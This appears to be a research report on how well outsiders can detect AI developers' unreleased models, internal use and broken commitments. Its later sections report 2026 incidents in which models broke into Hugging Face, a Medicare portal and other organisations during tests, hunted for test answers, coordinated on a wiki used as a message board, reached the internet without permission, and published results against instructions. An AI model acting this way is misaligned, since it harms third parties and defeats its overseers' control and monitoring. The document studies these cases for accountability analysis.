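A model can reach many people outside the company before anyone announces a release. Mistral gave selected partners a second, private connection to Large 4 to test its cyber abilities in more depth before the public launch. Journal du Net describes these partners as leading cybersecurity companies and state authorities. Stanciuc writes that Mistral identified its early testers only as governments and enterprises. We know about this access because Mistral disclosed it, but a competitor still couldn't have listed who had it.

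Ordinary users may also try a new model without knowing it. Mistral planned to make Large 4 the default in its products after A/B tests, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Developers also test models under code names on public comparison sites, where visitors rate two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Both count as releases here because people outside the company are using the model, but a competitor probably wouldn't hear about either.

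Updates cause a similar problem. Mistral's Large 4 gained 13 percentage points on one coding test in three weeks under the same name. Mistral advertised the change, but a developer that wanted to avoid attention could replace the model behind an existing product without renaming it. Customers might notice that the answers had changed, but they would have trouble proving that they were using a different model.

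Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major launches. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

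The public learned of this about a year and a half after the tests, although members of the public in India had been using the model at the time. The board found out sooner, through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who described the episode to the newspaper. He said the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the product more widely.

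This is the best example here of a promise between two companies, and it is discouraging. OpenAI and Microsoft were partners with a shared board, a much closer tie than most rivals have. The breach involved users outside the company, yet the board found out only because the product behaved strangely. Even then, it apparently had no penalty it was willing to use. Kokotajlo's account of the board's reaction is one person's recollection, but Microsoft has confirmed the breach.

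### Launch dates and safety documents

When a developer postpones a launch, outsiders can see that the model hasn't appeared but usually can't tell why. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI broke no commitment by shelving the launch, because a planned launch isn't a promise to a rival.

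If OpenAI had promised its competitors to hold the model back, they could easily have watched for a launch. But they couldn't have told from the absence of a launch whether OpenAI's engineers had also stopped using the model. Holding back a launch would do little to reassure a competitor worried about AI research automation if the company still used the model internally every day.

Developers also promise to publish safety documents with their models. These promises are a good test of how fast outsiders notice a breach, because each document is due at a release that everybody is already watching. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a document much like a system card. Reporters were asking about the missing card by early April. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card later. It published a short one about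 three weeks after the launch.

The detection lag was therefore between zero and ten days, which is very short for this subject. The quick detection didn't settle whether Google had broken a promise. At the White House in 2023, Google and other companies had committed to publish reports on significant new public models, but the commitment set no deadline. Google could also argue that an "experimental" model didn't count, even though the public could use it. Critics disagreed, and in August 2025 a group of 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments.

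Everyone had the same facts about Gemini 2.5 Pro within days, but they disagreed about what Google had promised. Faster detection would not have helped resolve that disagreement. The word "release" in the system card for Mythos Preview raises a similar problem.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Many developers publish policies in which they commit to hold a model back if it becomes too dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Six developers include both. Naver, Amazon and xAI include only the conditions on deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA include only those on development.

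OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, is one of the six. It divides dangerous abilities into two levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Outsiders can see when a High model launches and can test some of its safeguards once it is on sale, but they are unlikely to be able to see whether a Critical model had the right safeguards during development. They also depend on OpenAI to decide which level a model has reached.

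All twelve policies include terms for updating them, so a developer that finds a promise inconvenient can change it before having to act on it. Outsiders can easily spot the change by comparing the old and new versions, but the developer hasn't broken its promise.

Two of these policies now contain clauses that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025 with the second version of the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

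The event that triggers this clause is mostly visible. OpenAI can see that a competitor has released a model, buy access to it, and test whether it helps with dangerous requests. It would have more trouble checking safeguards that work behind the scenes, such as monitoring for suspicious customers. Outsiders could run many of the same tests and judge whether OpenAI had a good reason to change its rules. If OpenAI changed them without saying so, outsiders might also notice its products answering requests they used to refuse.

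OpenAI's threat to weaken its own safeguards if a rival's are weak is about as close as any published policy comes to the threats in the theory of repeated games, where each side's restraint depends on the other's. Carrying it out might do the rival little harm and put the public at more risk. The requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival limits the added risk, but it also weakens the threat.

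Anthropic's clause depends on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors, which is much harder to see. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among the eight policies with conditions for halting development. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate, and Anthropic would not pause if it lacked such a lead.

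To know whether it has such a lead, Anthropic has to know what its competitors have built, including the models they haven't released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's best unreleased model is three months ahead of the best model a competitor sells. If the competitor's own unreleased model is four months ahead of the one it sells, Anthropic is a month behind, and would pause while believing it was ahead. If Anthropic instead assumed that every competitor had an unreleased model four months ahead of the one it sells, it would conclude that it had no lead and carry on, even if a competitor had nothing better than what it sells.

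Competitors have the same problem when they try to assess Anthropic. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on the day version 3.0 took effect, and the press didn't find out for another 30 days. A competitor trying to work out in early March whether Anthropic had a significant lead would have left out Anthropic's best model. It couldn't have told whether the condition for a pause applied, and therefore whether Anthropic was keeping its policy.

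The clause also lets competitors influence Anthropic's decision about pausing by choosing what to reveal. A developer that boasts about a powerful unreleased model gives Anthropic a reason not to pause, while one that keeps quiet may lead Anthropic to overestimate its own lead. A developer that wanted a joint pause would have to admit that it was behind, which few companies would want to do, and convince Anthropic that this was true.

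There is a good argument for making restraint conditional. A developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor, and a promise that ignores this risk might be abandoned under pressure. OpenAI's clause is easier to check because a release triggers it. But a competitor can gain a lot from a model before releasing it, and OpenAI's clause covers that much less well. Anthropic's condition comes closer to what matters in a race, but nobody outside the companies can apply it with any confidence.

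### What the breaches cost

The visible consequences in these cases were minor. xAI faced complaints about Grok 3, Google got critical press coverage and a letter from politicians, and Microsoft had to withdraw a denial. None of them appears to have lost a major contract, paid a fine or faced retaliation from a competitor as a result. Some consequences would be hard to see, such as a researcher deciding to work elsewhere or an official trusting the company less. Still, this record gives developers little reason to fear missing a date or publishing a document late.

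Quick detection added little to the consequences of breaking a promise, because the people who noticed had few ways to respond. Users who wanted Grok 3's weights could complain or stop using xAI's products. Journalists could write about Google's missing model card. Competitors could have done more, but xAI's competitors lost little when it withheld an old model, and Google's had nothing obvious to gain from a fight over a document. Under the theory of self-enforcing agreements, someone hurt by the breach must be able to hurt the other side in return, and most of these promises had no such party.

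Promises that developers kept are also weak evidence about commitments between rivals. Mistral markets itself to customers who want to own and control their AI, and in September it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It would have looked foolish if it had not published Large 4. That incentive was reasonably strong, but it came from Mistral's customers and investors, and it would not have helped a rival that wanted Mistral to keep the weights private.

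Outsiders could check many release promises, at least roughly, but this was not enough to make developers keep them. A broken promise to hold back a dangerous model might provoke a much stronger response than a late model card did. None of these cases tests that, because no developer in them openly broke an agreement with a rival about something the rival badly wanted.

A dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX comes closest to showing how one developer might punish another. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX now owns and has renamed Grok Build, offers its users OpenAI's models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced plans to end this arrangement and proposed 12 November as the cut-off. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service when using its technology.

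OpenAI was worried about what SpaceX, a competitor, might do with OpenAI's models in private, but didn't accuse it of a publicly visible breach. It threatened to end access to the models, which users of the tool would have noticed. On 12 November, those users could see that OpenAI hadn't carried out the threat. OpenAI extended access temporarily, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that also covers the more capable Astra models.

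OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. The threat may have worked, or OpenAI may have decided it didn't want to lose the business. The companies haven't disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell which. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI's models are still available in Grok Build, but not whether SpaceX is following the new rules.

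## How far internal models run ahead, by the developers' own figures

Developers sometimes state in a system card when their staff began using a model, or publish an estimate of how much of their research AI now does. They usually publish these figures weeks or months after the events.

### Time from first use to release

To measure how long a developer had a model to itself, you need to know when its staff started using it. Developers rarely publish that date.

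| Model | First known internal use | Release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before launch | March 2023 | About six months |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | August 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Announced for selected partners on 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | June 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | 1 September 2026 | Probably three months at most |
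| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown, but the model existed by 10 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Probably at least 24 days |

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the GPT-4 figure. Microsoft's Bing tests in India in 2022 had already given some users results from an early version of the model, so OpenAI's access wasn't entirely exclusive during those six months.

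Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has shortened since then, and cite three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. They acknowledge in a footnote that three weeks is only how long METR had access to GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI's staff may have used it for much longer. Without GPT-5, the evidence for a shorter period is mostly a comparison of GPT-4 with Mythos Preview, which come from different companies and are three years apart.

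Anthropic mentions "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before its release, but the part of the system card containing this claim gives no start date. For the next version, a rival could work out a rough limit on how early internal use began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives June 2026 as the models' knowledge cutoff, the point at which their training data ends. The finished model therefore can't have existed before June, though staff may have used earlier snapshots.

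The dates for Astra come from the press. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported the model's delay on 10 August, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) covered its release. Sottiaux's post about the competitive advantage Astra gave OpenAI before general availability suggests that staff were making good use of it in between.

A gap of a given length may also matter more now than it did in 2023. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AI Frontiers gave a doubling time of about seven months in August 2025, while Anthropic put it at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Six months of progress at the older rate made the tasks about 1.8 times as long, a gain that takes less than three and a half months at the newer rate.

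### Models and dates the table leaves out

The table omits models that a developer uses but never releases. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one such model, which it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

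According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, with a smaller gain than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Thezvi estimates that this is about a month of progress.

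The gap looks larger on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi suspects that the general index understates Model 2, perhaps because Anthropic built it mainly for internal work. If so, a rival relying on that index would underestimate the model in the area the rival cared about most. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test, higher than its successor Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

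Nobody outside the companies knows how many internal models they have. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, according to AI Frontiers. Many of these could have been minor variants, but a rival could not have learned how many there were by counting xAI's launches.

Even a new release may not show rivals how capable a developer's best model is. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Five days later, it revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A competitor that bought access to Astra on launch day was therefore not testing OpenAI's best model, and it learned this quickly because OpenAI wanted to announce the proof.

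The 42-day figure for Mythos Preview also understates the internal lead, because it counts only the days until Anthropic announced the model for selected partners. Developers outside that group couldn't test a comparable model until June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than three months.

Rivals still couldn't properly test Fable 5 on frontier AI development, the ability they would most want to measure. Anthropic fitted it with filters that detect requests for this work, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. In the apps, Anthropic sends these requests to Opus 4.8, as it does with cybersecurity requests, and in the programming interface it blocks them by default. The company says it doesn't want to speed up developers that might have weaker safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but a rival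 testing Fable 5 on these tasks would mostly measure the filters and Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's own staff could use a model without the filters.

### How much AI research the models do

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, a category the company calls AL4. Anthropic reported 26% for August, up from under 1% in February.

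Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. A small change in how they classify it could change the result a lot. If Claude led 35% of the work and they wrongly put a quarter of that in a lower category, the index would show 26%. An outsider would need the underlying work records to discover the mistake, and those are the records a developer would least like to share.

OpenAI measures progress by the length of task that AI can do. On 6 September it said that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and according to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic's claim is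 about the share of work that AI leads, so a rival can't tell from the two claims which company is ahead.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into its production software. Anthropic's published figure for May was over 80%.

Anthropic reports a much smaller effect on the speed of its research than the severalfold increase these numbers might suggest. In the June system card for Mythos 5, it reported no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the speed had doubled. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the speed of research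 was in line with current trends.

Claude could lead 26% of the work without doubling the pace of research. Suppose that the 26% refers to the time the work would take without AI, and that Claude does its share instantly. The other 74% takes as long as before, so research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to make the rest of the work 48% faster. Writing most of the code needn't double the pace either, because researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

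One way Anthropic checks whether AI is speeding up its research is to compare each new model's score on its capabilities index with the trend for earlier models. If the speed-up were compounding, new models should rise further and further above the trend. Mythos Preview scored above it, but Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than AI's help with research in the model's *System Card* (2026), and said it was less confident in its conclusion than for any previous model. Mythos 5 departed from the trend by a similar amount, which Anthropic took as evidence against a compounding speed-up.

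This method can detect a speed-up only after it has helped produce a better model. It also faces Green and Porter's problem, since a model may do unusually well only because the developer used more computing power. Anthropic wasn't fully confident about the cause even with all its own records, and a rival that sees only the final score would be much less certain.

The companies have reasons to prefer some answers. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for compressing two years of AI progress into one, so Anthropic has some incentive to find that the pace has less than doubled. But a high figure for AI-led work might impress investors or support its argument for slowing the industry down. Anthropic's conclusions are more credible because METR's external tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 agreed with them. The evidence was weaker in February, when Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16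 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

If Anthropic is right that its pace has less than doubled, then by the earlier formula, (*s* − 1)*T*, having Mythos Preview to itself for 42 days gave it a lead of less than 42 days of work. The real lead was probably much smaller, because that limit is relative to a company that uses no AI, and Anthropic's rivals have good models too. If Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers 20% faster than their competitors, they would have gained a lead of about eight days. A model kept internal for a year could give a much larger lead.

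### What insiders told Axios

In Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions described a much larger gap. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control It* (2026), a detailed retelling, they said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than anything the companies had released. They said these models had made large advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and were difficult, "if not impossible," to control in internal tests.

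At both companies, some people thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. People there were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Business Today adds that one option was to offer the models' abilities through business, scientific and mathematical applications without giving the public full access.

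IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too ...* reports Anthropic's reply that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic may choose restraint even at a cost to itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In these replies, neither company disputed or confirmed the size of the gap.

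Axios didn't name its sources, and the retellings contain no test scores or dates to measure "far more capable" against. Worried people may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist. Coverage in many other outlets adds little, since they were all relaying the same report. Still, Axios had two dozen sources, and it would be surprising if they had all misjudged the models in the same way.

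The sources' account and Anthropic's description of Model 2 as only somewhat better than Mythos 5 could both be accurate if the companies trained much stronger models between mid-July, when the period Anthropic described ended, and November, when the sources spoke.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting anonymous sources. The week before the Axios report, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had built with an unreleased research version of Claude, according to Freedom Bunker. Mathematicians can check a published proof, and if it holds up, it is strong evidence that Alpöge and the model can do exceptional mathematics together. The proof wouldn't show how much of the work the model did, when Anthropic's staff began using it, or whether it is equally good at AI research.

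If the companies kept future models internal, competitors would lose one of their few ways of testing what a developer has built. Currently, they can at least buy a version of most important models eventually.

### What a rival could have learned, and when

If OpenAI had wanted to follow Anthropic's internal use during 2026, it could have started with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. The most capable model in that report was Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview the same month. OpenAI would have learned little from the March leak beyond the new model's name.

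OpenAI could not have found out when internal use began until 7 April, when Anthropic published the system card and an accompanying risk update. Anthropic also disclosed in the update that staff were using the model heavily for coding and data generation. OpenAI would therefore have learned about this use up to 42 days after it started.

OpenAI would have had to wait for information about Model 2 until 14 August, when Anthropic published its risk report. The report covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so the information was already a month old.

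Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. If staff start using a model the day after one report's cut-off, a rival may have to wait seven months to read about it, six for the next cut-off and one for publication. If the reports come every three months, the wait falls to four months. Quarterly reports would therefore meet the six-month limit in the first illustration of a self-enforcing commitment, but half-yearly reports would miss it by a month. Neither would meet the two-month limit in the second illustration.

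Leaks sometimes give earlier warning. In the spring of 2026, SmarterX reported that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model codenamed "Spud", and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff to expect a "very strong model" within weeks. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. A competitor could therefore have guessed that OpenAI's staff would soon be using the model, if they weren't already, but couldn't have known what they would use it for.

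Developers can also misjudge how far behind their rivals are. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its security researcher Logan Graham expected other companies to release models with similar hacking abilities in six to 18 months. OpenAI released Astra just under five months after the announcement. If Astra's abilities are comparable, even Graham's shortest estimate was slightly too long. OpenAI and others were already working on such models in April, but Anthropic presumably couldn't see how far along they were.

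A competitor can reasonably assume that each leading developer has a better model than the one it sells, and can guess from past gaps how long the developer has had it. This may be enough for planning the competitor's own research, but it is a poor way to check a promise, because a developer that breaks its promise may look the same from outside as one that keeps it.

Later in the year, Amodei suggested a 90-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor. If that rule had applied to Mythos Preview, some of the coding and data generation in the model's first 42 days might have broken it. Anthropic's index wouldn't have shown whether it did, because the headline figure covers Claude as a whole. That figure could rise because an older model was leading more of the work, even if nobody had used the new one.

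Anthropic's own statement about how its staff used Mythos Preview would have been the most useful evidence for a rival. Anthropic could publish it without admitting to a breach because it had made no promise to wait. A developer that had broken such a promise would have a strong reason to leave out a statement like this.

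## How incidents with unreleased models came to light

Incidents can give rivals information that a developer never planned to publish. In 2026, models from several developers got into other people's websites and computer systems, mostly while the developers were testing the models. Outsiders now know roughly when most of these incidents happened, when the developer found out and when the public did. These dates show how long events inside a developer can stay hidden.

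### A victim that noticed

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on or whose they were.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills, and they entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and linked its agents to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.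 OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the public first heard of it at a security conference on 5 August, about ten weeks after the team noticed it. Fortune also reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier weeks comes mostly from OpenAI.

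It is therefore hard to say when OpenAI "knew". In June, one of its executives could have mistakenly but in good faith assured a rival that the models under test had no internet access.

The incident also revealed a model that rivals might otherwise never have heard of. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

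### Incidents that developers found in their own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in all, while trying to complete a hacking exercise. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

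The April cases had gone unnoticed for about three months, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's own records. Once the company looked, it found them in two days.

OpenAI made a similar discovery in August while reviewing earlier runs because of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 18 June, one of its unreleased models had been researching medical spending when it got into non-public files on an Australian government website with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

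OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. This was 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency's security team saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach after nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

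On 16 September, between the email and Albanese's announcement, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. None of the reports mentioned the Medicare portal. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. This is defensible, because it gives a victim time to repair its systems before the weakness becomes public. But a rival reading the six reports that day could not have known that OpenAI had left out a more serious case.

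In another case, OpenAI knew about the incident early but took a long time to disclose it. It had asked a model designed to work alone for long periods to find faster ways of training a small language model, and to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model also posted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but did not describe the incident publicly until 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* puts the delay at ten weeks or more. During that time, OpenAI announced that the same model had disproved a mathematical conjecture, but did not mention its misbehaviour.

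Others working on the same training problem saw the post before OpenAI closed it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders were using the unreleased model's research weeks before OpenAI explained how that research had reached them.

### Incidents that came out through the press

In May and June, thousands of AI agents used a German-language wiki for programmers as a message board, where they traded answers to a timed test. They began posting links there on 24 May, according to Willison's timeline. A human moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June.

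The moderator noticed the agents after nine days, nearly as fast as Hugging Face announced its intrusion. But Hugging Face had security staff who could work out that they were dealing with AI agents, while the moderator had only the strange links on the wiki to go on. Nobody publicly connected the links with an AI developer until outside researchers found them in late August while looking for traces of unauthorised agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September.

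OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and said that such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that unnamed employees had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents, and that this one didn't belong in a report on Hugging Face because the two were unrelated. That may be true, but OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki incident anywhere else either.

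Less is known about a similar case at Google. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that a Gemini model gained access to the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed it in September, after a press report. bzh.life calls it the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest cases happened a month before it, so incidents don't always become public in the order they happened.

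### How long each incident stayed hidden

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model's post on GitHub | By about 11 May | Soon afterwards | 20 July | OpenAI | At least 10 weeks |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
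| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
| German wiki | From 24 May | Unclear, but some staff knew weeks before the report | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | 15 weeks |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Unknown | September | The press, then Google | About 13 to 21 weeks |

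The Hugging Face intrusion became public within days because the victim noticed it and had the skill to investigate. The other incidents took at least ten weeks to become public. Developers who disclosed incidents voluntarily did not do so much sooner than those forced to by the press, though six cases are too few to generalize from.

The totals don't show how widely the time to disclosure varied once developers knew of an incident. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within a day of making the connection, and Anthropic published its three incidents six days after finding them. But OpenAI waited four weeks to tell the victim in the Medicare case, and was silent about the GitHub post for nearly all of the ten weeks. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay in Anthropic's case but hardly at all in the GitHub case, where a duty to report might have helped. According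 to Transformer, OpenAI may not have been legally obliged to report even the Hugging Face intrusion.

Some cases also came to light because of others. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had confessed, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its own records after the Hugging Face intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have traced it through its own alert on 19 July. If OpenAI had missed it too, the Anthropic and Medicare cases might well have stayed hidden for much longer.

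The delay in the Hugging Face case falls within both the two-month and six-month limits used to illustrate a self-enforcing commitment. The other delays exceed two months but not six. This comparison is biased in the developers' favor because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. In December, the longest delay anyone can observe for an April incident is about eight months. OpenAI told the Australian parliament in October that it was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. If it finds a case from that month and publishes it in December 2026, the delay will be about 13 months.

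### Testing a model and putting it to work

Most of these incidents reveal little about how staff use unreleased models in their daily work. The models that broke into Hugging Face, the three organisations in Anthropic's review and the companies in Google's case were all taking cybersecurity tests, and the agents on the German wiki were apparently taking a test too. A promise to delay internal use would probably still allow testing, because a developer has to know what a model can do before it can choose safeguards. If so, none of these tests would have broken a rule like the 90-day wait that Amodei suggested. The incidents do show how long outsiders wait to hear about a test that has gone wrong.

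The Medicare case is less clear. OpenAI called the task an internal evaluation, while Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had used the model to research public spending on medicine. Both descriptions could be accurate, since developers often test a model by giving it realistic work. A rival enforcing a promise about internal use would have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the task was for.

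Only the long-running model that posted on GitHub was clearly in internal use, and OpenAI says that this use was limited and monitored. The post itself came from an internal evaluation. What OpenAI disclosed about its response to the model's misbehavior is more useful evidence than the post. OpenAI stopped its staff from using the model, added safeguards, and then gave some of them access again. This all happened several weeks before OpenAI published anything.

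Rivals therefore learned about the pause only after it had ended. The pause also seems to have slowed OpenAI's internal work. Transformer quotes an employee known as Roon, who wrote that the company had taken down "a well loved system" for more testing "at expense to internal acceleration". If OpenAI had stopped using the model because of an agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic couldn't have seen whether OpenAI was keeping its side or when it started using the model again.

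The public had known since May that this model existed and was very good at mathematics, but learned nothing about how OpenAI's staff were using it until two months later. Even then, OpenAI didn't say how many people had access or how much of their research the model did.

### The incidents that nobody hears about

Every incident in the table became public after a model touched something outside the company. An incident that leaves no outside trace is much less likely to become known, however serious it is. thezvi makes this point about OpenAI's long-running model, whose known escapes were mostly attempts to report finished work. People were bound to notice those, but they might never have caught a model that got out for another reason.

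The same effect hides work in which nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's model was doing AI research when it looked for a faster way to train a small language model, and outsiders found out because it did not follow an instruction. If it had posted its results only on Slack, as instructed, OpenAI would have had the same discovery and nobody else would have known about it. A developer that breaks a promise not to use a model for AI research would normally be using a model that follows instructions, and its engineers would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

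Rivals therefore can't use the number of known incidents to estimate how many remain unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders discover half of the incidents that affect the outside world, and that they know of five. About ten incidents then affected the outside world. If those ten are half of all incidents, the total is about 20. If they are only one in a hundred, the total is about 1,000. A rival couldn't tell from the five known cases which total is closer to the truth.

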